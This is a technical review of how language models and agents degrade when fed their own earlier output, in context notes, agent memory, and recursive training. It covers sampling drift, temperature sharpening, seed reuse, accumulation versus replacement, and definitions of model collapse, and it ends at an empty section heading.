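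Their remedy, ACE, stores the notes as separate numbered entries. A model proposes new entries, and an ordinary program merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can erase everything. Counters record how often each entry helped or misled the agent. ACE raised average performance across AppWorld's tests from 42.4% to 59.4%. The method still needs reliable feedback, because without it the notes can fill up with false entries. When the model had to update its notes on labelling financial documents without seeing the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

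Notes can deteriorate even when everything that goes into them is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Dylan Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model was given the correct solutions and updated a set of notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

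In a further experiment on a larger set of puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% with ordinary updating and 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit existing ones. When it could only add notes, it solved 50% if it saw its existing notes while writing new ones and 70% if it didn't. Editing and rereading old notes therefore each lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The effect of rereading resembles self-conditioning. Keeping the raw solutions and writing no notes gave the best result, 76.6%.

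Accuracy also declined with more capable models. When GPT-5.5 managed its own notes, its accuracy rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still higher than without notes.

### Errors in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, so a mistake can outlast the conversation in which it arose. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted false values into an agent's memory, and 80% of these values remained at the end of the dialogue. They raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the false record. When asked to find the fault without being told that the answer was wrong, the model detected nothing in two thirds of cases.

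Correcting the conversation may therefore come too late. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors from turn to turn and found that they usually passed more through updates to the memory than through the exchanges themselves. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing the exchange alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error.

Deleting a false note may not stop a model from writing it again. Suppose a shopping agent concludes from one success that the first search result is always the best, and buys the first result every time for a week. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent's records still show a week of those purchases, and a model looking for lessons in the records may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a statistical association between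 old and new rules, which does not prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

The proposed remedy is to keep records of what the agent did and how each task ended. For each new task, a model can write fresh advice from those records, which the program discards afterwards. In a simulated household, an agent running on Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of its tasks when the program discarded the advice and 26.7% when it stored the advice for later use. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96% and 92.7%. Raw records are probably safer to keep than the model's conclusions because, although they contain the model's own actions, they also include the environment's response, which the model did not write.

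The records still have to be accurate. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added noise to a driving agent's stored examples, and the agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 runs.

### Which tasks need the earlier replies

A model's earlier replies can safely be omitted when it can rebuild what it needs from text it did not write. In Huang's data, models handled new requests about equally well with and without their earlier replies. Follow-up messages depended more on those replies. Without them, Qwen3-4B's answers won about 40% of comparisons and GPT-5.2's about 30%.

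Follow-ups also differ in how much earlier output the model needs to see. One user asked for a plan for a set of storage drives and then listed new priorities. A model could use those priorities to write a better plan without seeing the first. Another user had asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." A model can't understand that message without the references, but the program needs to restore only the reply that listed them. Similarly, the sliding window in the running-sum experiment worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed from its earlier answers.

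Revising a draft, continuing a story and debugging a program all depend on the model's earlier work, as does any task where the model must stick to choices it has already made, such as characters' names. Anthropic advises against relying on summaries when a task requires precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables. An agent can sometimes save its work in a file and reread it, but it will also reread any mistakes in the file.

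For these tasks, repairing an error is better than omitting the text that contains it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the turn at which a conversation went wrong so that a program can fix it. It cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often correct an error when told where it is. In the Tarnwick conversation, the program or the user would change 1894 to 1849 and correct the bridge's age in the model's reply before asking for the timeline.

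## How training on model output erases rare content

Trimming or repairing a context doesn't affect text already in a training set. In recursive training, each model in a series learns from text that earlier models wrote, so later models may never see what that text leaves out. In the harshest form, the replace regime, each generation's text replaces all the older data. This case is the easiest to analyse and shows most clearly how rare content gets lost. However, few developers would train a model this way, and keeping the older data changes the outcome considerably.

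### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made the problem widely known. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the data a model generates pollute the next model's training set. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and styles. This loss is easy to miss because most text consists of common words. In late collapse, the model's output has little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

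Shumailov and colleagues name three errors that can build up over the generations:

- Statistical approximation error arises because every training sample is finite and may miss something. They consider it the primary one.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data. Suppose the bridges in a region mostly opened around 1850 or around 1930. A single bell curve fitted to those years peaks around 1890, when hardly any bridges opened. On its own, this error does damage only once, since the next bell curve can fit the first one perfectly.
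- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a model that could represent it.

The list leaves out decoding, which turns out to matter a great deal.

### How chance removes a rare word

Imagine a learner that makes only the first kind of error. It gives each word exactly the frequency that the word has in its training sample. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the probability that a word of frequency p is missing from a sample of M tokens:

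$$P(\text{missing}) = (1-p)^M$$

A word that makes up one token in a thousand has a chance of 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, of being absent from a sample of 1,000 tokens. If it is absent, a learner that copies the sample's word frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so it can't appear in any later generation.

Nothing in this process favours common words. The expected frequency of the word stays at 0.001, because in the 63% of samples that contain it, its average frequency is about 0.0016. But a word can recover from a low frequency and not from zero, so the losses accumulate. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive a simple approximation for this. If a sample would contain c copies of a word on average at the start, the probability that the word is gone by generation t is about

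$$e^{-2c/t}$$

once t is more than a few generations. With one expected copy, the word is gone after ten generations in about 82% of runs. With 100 expected copies, it is almost certain to survive ten generations and has about a 14% chance of being gone after 100.

Biologists know this process as genetic drift, the loss of gene variants by chance in a small population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, borrows their measure of diversity, H, which is the probability that two randomly chosen tokens differ. Suppose that someone picks two tokens at random from a new sample of M, with replacement. With probability 1/M both picks land on the same token, so they can't differ. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old distribution and differ with probability H. Expected diversity therefore shrinks by the same factor in every generation:

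$$\mathbb{E}[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^t$$

With samples of 1,000 tokens, the overall measure of diversity takes 693 generations to halve. A word expected to appear once per sample will almost certainly have disappeared long before then, so the measure can stay high while rare words are being lost.

Phrases are more easily lost than words, because a phrase such as "Tarnwick Bridge Company" is rarer than any of the words in it. Riis started with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran ten generations of training on model output, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. Rare three-word sequences disappeared, and the model increasingly had to predict from a shorter context. Its text stayed fluent but became more generic.

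Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly. A softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a lost word could in principle return. This is more likely when every generation starts from the same pretrained model, as in most of the language experiments below, because that model was already trained on the word. Gilestro found that small networks trained to generate sequences spread some probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. A network that generated images concentrated on the most common ones and lost diversity faster.

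The formula can still be accurate for a network. Benati and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small network on its own predictions of sequences with 30 possible states, a far simpler task than modeling language. They used 100,000 samples per generation. Over 100 runs, the first state disappeared after about 311 generations on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the theory.

### Why variation shrinks although its average does not

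Chance has a similar effect on quantities that vary continuously. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyse the process that Ott also studied, in which a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to n numbers drawn from the previous one. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor:

$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

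The last term is a chi-squared random variable divided by its mean, so its average is 1 and the expected variance never changes.

Yet in any single series the variance eventually goes to zero. With 100 numbers per generation, the variance typically rises or falls by about 14% each generation. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 0.98, of the original variance. A typical series thus loses about 1% of its variance per generation, so the median variance halves about every 69 generations and falls to roughly a thousandth of its original value after 690. The average across series stays constant only because a few series end up with enormous variances.

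The centre of the curve also drifts, because each refit shifts it slightly. After 69 generations, it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began. The curve is then too narrow and in the wrong place, which is a simple version of late collapse.

Larger samples slow this process proportionally. With a million numbers per generation, the median variance takes about 690,000 generations to halve. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting through sampling alone takes a long time in simple, well-fitted models. Ott adds that the variance need not vanish if each generation draws a larger sample than the last. The loss per generation is roughly 1/n, so the total stays finite if the samples grow fast enough, which means approximately faster than in proportion to the number of generations.

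Sampling noise can therefore explain why very rare words vanish within ten generations, but not why some language models trained on large samples produce little except repeated phrases by then.

### A bias that larger samples do not remove

Decoding can change the distribution much faster than chance does. Suppose a perfect learner with unlimited data has two ways to continue a sentence, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a program samples from it at temperature 0.8. Dividing the scores by 0.8 raises the odds between the two options to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The next model learns these new odds exactly, and sampling sharpens them again. After k generations, the odds are

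$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1.25^k}$$

The split is 62 to 38 after one generation, about 78 to 22 after five and 98 to 2 after ten. A rare option shrinks much faster: one that starts at 1% falls to about 0.3% after one generation and 0.08% after two.

With samples of 1,000, chance would typically move the 60% option by about five percentage points in either direction over ten generations. With a million samples, the shift would be about 0.15 points. The temperature moves it by 38 points in the same time, always in the same direction, whatever the sample size. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that low settings of top-p (the threshold in nucleus sampling) or top-k (which samples only from the k most likely tokens) also prune the tail before the next model is trained.

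Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested where such sharpening comes from. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, fine-tuned it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds, carrying the weights forward each time. In theory, training on exact samples from a model has no systematic effect on it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[\nabla \log p(y)\bigr] = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

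Training on an answer raises its probability. Averaged over all the answers the model might have given, these changes cancel out because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training therefore doesn't push the model consistently in one direction, but rare answers can still disappear by chance.

In practice, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Two ordinary design choices caused this. The loop trained on each answer twice, and by the second pass the model had already moved towards that answer, so the cancellation no longer held. The loop also used a top-p of 0.95, which leaves only one token to sample whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.95. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the truncation grew stronger as the model sharpened.

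| Training and sampling | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% |

*Results for Qwen3-1.7B, from Sumit and colleagues.*

When Sumit and colleagues combined one pass with exact sampling, entropy stayed level, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. They ran this combination only once.

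Under the standard loop, the model's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its accuracy on the fifth of answers in which it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed both the sharpening and the increase in confident mistakes.

### The 2024 experiment in Nature

The best-known evidence for collapse in language models predates this work on decoding. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They continued this for nine generations and repeated each experiment five times.

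The model generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and returns the most likely complete one. Like greedy decoding, beam search favours bland and repetitive text.

After fine-tuning on the human articles, the model had a mean perplexity of 34 on the test text. In one setting, later generations used none of the original data and trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and the plotted perplexities run from the mid-30s to around 60. The article describes a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which makes sense only as the size of the increase. In the other setting, every generation included a random 10% of the original data and trained for ten epochs. The plotted values stay between about 32 and 42, which the article calls minor degradation. Because the number of epochs also differed, the comparison does not isolate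 the benefit of the human data.

Later generations produced more text to which the original model gave a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. In one example, the first model continued an input about the builders of medieval church towers with a garbled but relevant passage on architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

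The researchers thought repeated phrases might be causing the damage, so they tried a strong repetition penalty. The penalty made the results worse. It forced the models to use less likely continuations, and perplexity was about twice as high as in the original experiment.

### How far the objections weaken it

Critics can object that the model was tiny, that beam search is a poor way to generate open-ended text, and that real developers don't throw away their old data. The last objection is probably the most serious, and it applies to every experiment that replaces old data with model output. In one respect the test was milder than a closed loop, because every continuation started from a block of human text.

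Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested the objection to beam search directly in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They ran a similar loop for nine generations with six decoding methods, using GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2. Each continuation followed 256 tokens of human text.

| Decoding | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before recursive training | 29.3 | 13.4 |
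| Greedy | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Five-way beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Plain sampling | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 49.0 | 21.8 |

*Perplexity on human text after nine generations, from Drayson and colleagues. Starting values differ slightly between methods.*

For SmolLM2, the objection largely holds. Beam search did severe damage, while plain sampling did little. GPT-2 deteriorated with every method, and plain sampling was the worst of the four that involve chance. Almost every short word sequence in its text was unique, but the text no longer resembled human writing.

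A likely reason is that plain sampling preserves a model's mistakes as well as its rare words. If GPT-2 gives too much probability to nonsense, some of that nonsense enters the next training set. Top-k and top-p sampling remove it along with part of the genuine tail. Some truncation may therefore help a poor model, while a good model loses more from it. Even a seemingly mild temperature of 0.9 cut a score for the variety of word sequences by about 70% in both models.

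Shumailov's team said that they could easily repeat the experiment with larger models, but chose not to because of the energy it would use. Later researchers found losses in models with 7 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than leading models. Xie and Hu cite work suggesting that larger models can make collapse worse.

### Which parts of language disappear

Perplexity doesn't show what kind of content a model has lost, so in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured three kinds of variety in the news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories written by six generations of OPT-350M. Lexical diversity includes the share of three-word sequences that are unique. Syntactic diversity is how much sentences differ on average in grammatical structure, and semantic diversity is how much they differ on average in meaning.

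Sentence structure and wording lost more variety than meaning did. In stories, syntactic diversity fell from 4.23 in the first model's output to 1.96 in the sixth's, compared with 4.84 in human stories. The share of unique three-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 38.6%. Semantic diversity rose slightly, from 41.4 to 42.5, so the stories were still about different things, but their sentences fitted together less well. In abstracts, syntactic diversity first rose and then fell back.

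Much of the loss in word variety happened before any model had trained on generated text. In human stories, 70.6% of three-word sequences were unique, compared with 44.2% in the output of the first model, which had learned only from human writing. Decoding probably contributed, since the stories were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that favor likely words. The later decline therefore reflects both retraining and repeated sampling at these settings, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

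A common writing habit can also become more frequent while variety shrinks. Human-written abstracts in the data often contained a link to code or data. After a few generations, the models were putting several links in a single abstract.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* examines this loss in more detail, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them to create the next generation. They counted how often 50 grammatical constructions appeared in LLaMA-2's output. After ten generations, the entropy of the rarest quarter of constructions had fallen to 32% of its original value, while that of the most common quarter had fallen to 88%.

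Irregular verb forms declined by 42.7%. By the third generation, rare forms such as "wrung" were giving way to regular ones such as "wringed". Common forms such as "went" lasted longer, and after ten generations "went" was still used correctly in 94% of suitable contexts. Verbs also became more regular in German and Turkish.

Constructions that depend on the surrounding discourse, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Resampling also removes rare constructions first, so the paper seems to go too far in arguing that ordinary accounts of collapse predict uniform decay and can't explain why some constructions disappear before others. A construction's frequency correlated at 0.73 with how long it survived, so rarity alone could account for about half of the variation in survival.

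The same models became more systematic before they deteriorated. A score for how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Researchers who stopped after three generations could have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Some of the paper's evidence is weaker. The paper measures how steeply word frequency falls with rank, and treats a drop in the exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as a sign that the distribution narrowed. But a lower exponent normally means a flatter distribution, with more weight on rare words. The models also generated text at temperature 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, so these sampling settings may have caused much of the loss.

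### When the same random numbers return

Some very fast collapses instead come from reusing the same seed (the number that determines a program's random draws) in every generation. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages for three generations. The share of unique four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in a run that used the same seed in every generation, but was still 95% in a run that used a new seed each time. The runs differed only in the line of code that set the seed.

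The texts came from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to q. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at a given step.

Suppose a text can begin with "The", with probability 0.6, or "In", with probability 0.4, and the word with the highest ratio of probability to random draw is chosen. If the draws are 1.5 for "The" and 0.5 for "In", the ratios are 0.4 and 0.8, so "In" is chosen. With separate draws for each text, "In" would open about 40% of them. When all texts share these draws, it opens every text in which its probability is above 0.25. Fine-tuning on these texts makes "In" more likely, so if the next generation reuses the same draws, "In" also opens texts where its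 probability was previously too low.

The fast loss happened only when the random draws were both shared across texts and repeated across generations. Under those conditions, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell to between 4.5% and 38% in seven models from five families. In four of the series, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts. When each text had its own seed and kept it across generations, more than 99% of the sequences remained unique.

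The collapse also damaged the model's weights. Liu and Han took the third-generation model from a collapsed series and generated texts with a separate seed for each. The output became much more varied, but 46% of the new texts still began with the phrase that had filled every text before. The fast loss did not appear at temperature 0.7.

At least one published study of model collapse used a similar setup. It sent Gemma-2-27B 64 identical empty prompts at a time, all with the same seed, and restarted the seeds in every run. In the data it released for one generation, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not claim that this explains the study's results. It also cannot explain the experiment in *Nature*, which used beam search, a method that normally makes no random draws.

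The remedy is to give every text its own seed. With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted only slowly, as theories of accumulating error predict. The other three became incoherent within three generations, and one of them wrote long runs of brackets and punctuation. Nearly all the four-word sequences in their output were still unique, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the problem. Most of the results come from a single series per setting, with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

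## What counts as model collapse, and whether human data prevents it

Most of the experiments described so far discarded the older data in every generation. Developers can instead keep it and add generated text, which is called the accumulate regime. Some researchers conclude that this prevents model collapse, while others conclude that collapse can occur when only 1% of the training data is generated. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse.

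### Eight meanings of one term

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and counted eight definitions of the term. Some researchers switch definitions within a paper without saying so.

| Measure | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error | Error rises fast and far (papers rarely say how far) |
| Error | Error is higher than with human data alone |
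| Error | Error keeps growing without limit over the generations |
| Variance | Outputs become less and less varied until they are nearly identical |
| Scaling | Extra data no longer improves the model as much as human data would |
| Coverage | Whole groups of cases vanish or blur together |
| Coverage | Rare cases vanish |
| Invented content | Models produce things that the real data would not contain |

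Error here means the expected loss on real data. For a language model, that is the logarithm of its perplexity.

In 2023 Sina Alemohammad and others trained a series of image generators on faces, including some made by earlier generators. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because they defined collapse as any increase in error. Another team later concluded from the same figure that the models had avoided collapse, because it counted only error that grows without limit.

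A definition can also hide the cause of a problem. In the repeated bell-curve fitting described earlier, the average distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the drifting centre, although the shrinking variance seems the more obvious cause.

### One regression, several verdicts

Linear regression makes the disagreement exact. Suppose a program predicts a bridge's cost from d facts about it, such as its length and width, by multiplying each fact by a weight and adding the results. People supply the costs of T bridges, and these costs include random variation with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these costs. It then generates new costs for the same bridges by adding fresh random variation, also with variance σ², to its predictions. The next model learns from the new costs.

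The excess error is the expected squared error beyond the variation that no model could predict. If the d facts are unrelated and on the same scale, the excess error of the first model is

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

When each generation's training data replaces the previous generation's, each model starts from its predecessor's weights and adds an independent estimation error of the same size. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that the excess error after n generations is then n times E₁, the excess error after one generation.

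Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out what happens if every batch stays in the training set. After n generations the set holds n equal batches, and the best fit to them is the weights $w_n$. A new batch on its own would give $w_n + e_{n+1}$, where $e_{n+1}$ is its estimation error. The new batch makes up only 1/(n+1) of the enlarged set, so the next model's weights are

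$$w_{n+1} = \frac{n\,w_n + (w_n + e_{n+1})}{n+1} = w_n + \frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

Squaring the error turns the factor 1/(n+1) into 1/(n+1)², and the total stays finite:

$$E_n = E_1\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.645\,E_1$$

The bound holds even though the human share of the data, 1/n, falls towards zero. Each new batch matches, on average, the fit to all earlier data, so it doesn't shift the weights in any particular direction. Its random error also has less effect as the set grows. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

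More data alone does not explain this. If each model trains on an equally large set that comes entirely from its immediate predecessor, the error still grows, though only with the logarithm of n.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 10 | 100 | Grows in proportion to n |
| Latest model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows with log n |
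| All batches so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | Approaches 1.645 |
| As many batches, all from people | 0.1 | 0.01 | Approaches 0 |

*Excess error as a multiple of E₁, calculated from the formulas of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. The last row assumes that people supply new costs for the same bridges each time.*

Whether the accumulating models have collapsed depends on the definition. They have not collapsed if the term means that error grows without limit, because their error stays bounded. That error is still higher than after the first generation, when the data came only from people, so they have collapsed if any increase counts. They also fail the scaling test, because 100 batches of data from people would have cut the error to a hundredth. They pass the variance test, because the program adds full-sized random variation every time.

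### Accumulation in language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation started from an untrained network and made one pass through the data. The researchers then sampled a new set of stories of the same size from the trained model and either replaced the existing data with it or added it to them.

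| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

*Perplexity on held-out stories, converted from the losses that Gerstgrasser and colleagues report. Temperature is 1 unless stated.*

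Accumulation prevented the damage in every case. When the replacement set for the smallest model grew to the same size as the accumulated one, perplexity still rose to 8.8, so the original stories made a difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even when the data isn't human writing.

The improvement under accumulation may partly reflect longer training, because the later models trained on more text. In a side experiment with a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a perplexity of 12.9 (lower is better). Adding three generated batches lowered it to 9.8, but three passes through the original fifth, with no generated text, lowered it further, to 7.3.

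Average error can also miss a loss of coverage. In the same paper, a series of image models trained on a growing set of face pictures got worse only slowly, but later models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. They could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them.

### How 1% can count as collapse

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its training data, size or computing budget grows. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) define collapse as a change in that law. They find such changes in theory and in experiments with arithmetic and Llama 2.

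For example, a model might never mention facts that come up less than once in a million tokens of human text. Ten million tokens of human writing would contain such a fact up to ten times, but the model's output would never contain it. A second model trained on that output would improve along the usual curve until it has learned what the output contains, and then stop improving. According to Gerstgrasser's team, the theory also implies that enough human data overcomes the problem.

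In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a kind of regression, even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger training sets may stop improving the model unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

For example, suppose that real bridges cost 100 pounds more for every extra centimetre, while the generated costs imply 90 pounds. A model trained on an enormous set with 1% generated costs will learn 99.9 pounds, and its error would be larger if the generated costs were further from the real ones. More data with the same mixture removes random error but not this error, so it counts as collapse under the scaling definition, even though the estimate is wrong by only 0.1%.

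The theorem is therefore compatible with Gerstgrasser's, though one team emphasises the upper limit on the error and the other the lower. In the accumulating regression, the error stays between E₁ and 1.645 times E₁, however much data the models add.

The theories also differ over whether generated data has a systematic bias. Gerstgrasser's proof assumes that each batch represents the model that produced it accurately on average. Sampling at low temperature violates this assumption because it over-represents likely outputs. If every batch pushed the weights by the same amount b in the same direction, accumulating data would reduce successive pushes to b/2, b/3, b/4 and so on. The total would still reach 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after 100, and it would keep growing without limit.

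*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a more general process. With low-temperature sampling, a single output eventually dominates the data, even if each round adds a limited amount of outside data. The TinyStories models did well at temperature 0.3, but four generations are too few to rule out a slow drift of this kind.

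The evidence from larger language models is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) criticises the language experiments behind strong collapse as too simple, since they used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and children's stories. Its own tests cover only one round of training on synthetic data. Model-written textbook-style passages often made the new model worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from rephrased web pages. That fits the theory of lost tails, since rephrasing starts from existing content.

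### When the training budget is fixed

Under accumulation, each model trains on all the earlier data, which computing budgets may not allow. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues therefore studied an intermediate case where all the data accumulates but each model trains on only a sample of it. According to Schaeffer's team, the test error appears to stabilise, though nobody had proved that it must.

Rare content is at greater risk of being lost in this regime. Suppose every generation adds as many pages as people originally wrote, and each model trains on a random sample of a million pages. About 100,000 of those pages come from people in generation 10, but only 10,000 in generation 100. A fact found on one human page in 50,000 would appear about twice in the earlier sample and usually not at all in the later one, unless the generated pages repeat it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that research comparing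 these regimes had examined only error, not coverage.

For a fixed compute budget, mixing rewritten text with human text can work better than using human text alone. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) includes the computation needed to produce the rewrites in the budget. The best share of rewritten text rose with the budget, and was estimated from a fitted curve to be 32% at 10²² arithmetic operations. A model trained with that share beat one trained without rewrites on most benchmarks.

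Resampling still doesn't fully replace new human data. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) examines how best to allocate a fixed number of fine-tuning examples in physics and mathematics. A new real question generally helped more than another generated answer to an old one. Questions a model generated from the old ones seemed useful at first, but their advantage disappeared when the comparison used equal numbers of examples.

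### Is one human data point enough?

In May 2026 King's College London announced, in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The underlying research, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), concerns exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. A later version appeared in *Physical Review Letters*.

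A coin is about the simplest member of that class. Suppose a model generates heads with probability p. It generates M flips, takes the share of heads as its new p, and repeats. Eventually a batch comes up all heads or all tails, and from then on the model can't generate anything else. But if every batch also includes one flip of the real coin, a model stuck on tails can generate heads again as soon as the real coin lands heads, so it never collapses for good, even if M is a million. This is surprising because one extra data point in a million would normally make no difference.

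But a model can avoid collapse and still be badly wrong. For a real coin with probability q of heads, and m real flips per generation, the formula derived by Jangjoo and colleagues implies that in the long run

$$\text{density of } p \;\propto\; p^{\,2mq-1}\,(1-p)^{\,2m(1-q)-1}$$

With a fair coin and one real flip per generation, both exponents are zero, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The model still produces both heads and tails, but its estimate no longer reflects that the coin is fair. About 50 real flips per generation would typically keep the estimate within five percentage points of the true value, however many generated flips are added.

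Rare content would need far more human text. If a word makes up one token in a million, and each generation receives one token of human text, that text reintroduces the word about once in a million generations. The paper is also more cautious than the announcement, stating that the benefit of outside data depends on the model and on where the data comes from. A prior, which is a built-in assumption about likely parameter values, prevents collapse in one of the paper's examples but not in another. The researchers still hope to test the idea on neural networks.

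### A loss function that delays the damage

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose method let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. The method and the figure match those in *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025). Its truncated cross-entropy ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. For example, if a model gives "in" a probability of 0.97 after "The bridge opened", it learns nothing from that word, but it does learn from the year that follows if it gave the year a probability of only 0.8. Since models are especially confident about text they wrote themselves, the rule should skip more generated text than human text.

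The researchers tested the new method on two models with about a billion parameters, over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the older data, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. This is harsher than accumulation, because the older human text is not kept in its original form. To measure forgetting, they asked the models to choose between true and false continuations of passages from the training data, and counted a score below 75% as failure (guessing gives 50%). Ordinary training failed between the first and second generations, and the new method failed after three. The paper reports this as a 2.3-fold delay in its summary but a 1.7-fold delay in its conclusion.

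Broader tests are less encouraging. The researchers averaged a Llama model's scores on grammar, common sense and factual recall after training it on Wikipedia text. Trained only on human text, the model averaged 65.9% with the ordinary method and 67.8% with the new one. After five rounds of regeneration, the scores were 59.4% and 61.1%. The new method scored higher both times, but its score fell just as much, so on these tests it seems to improve training in general more than it protects against generated text.

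### Must future models get worse?

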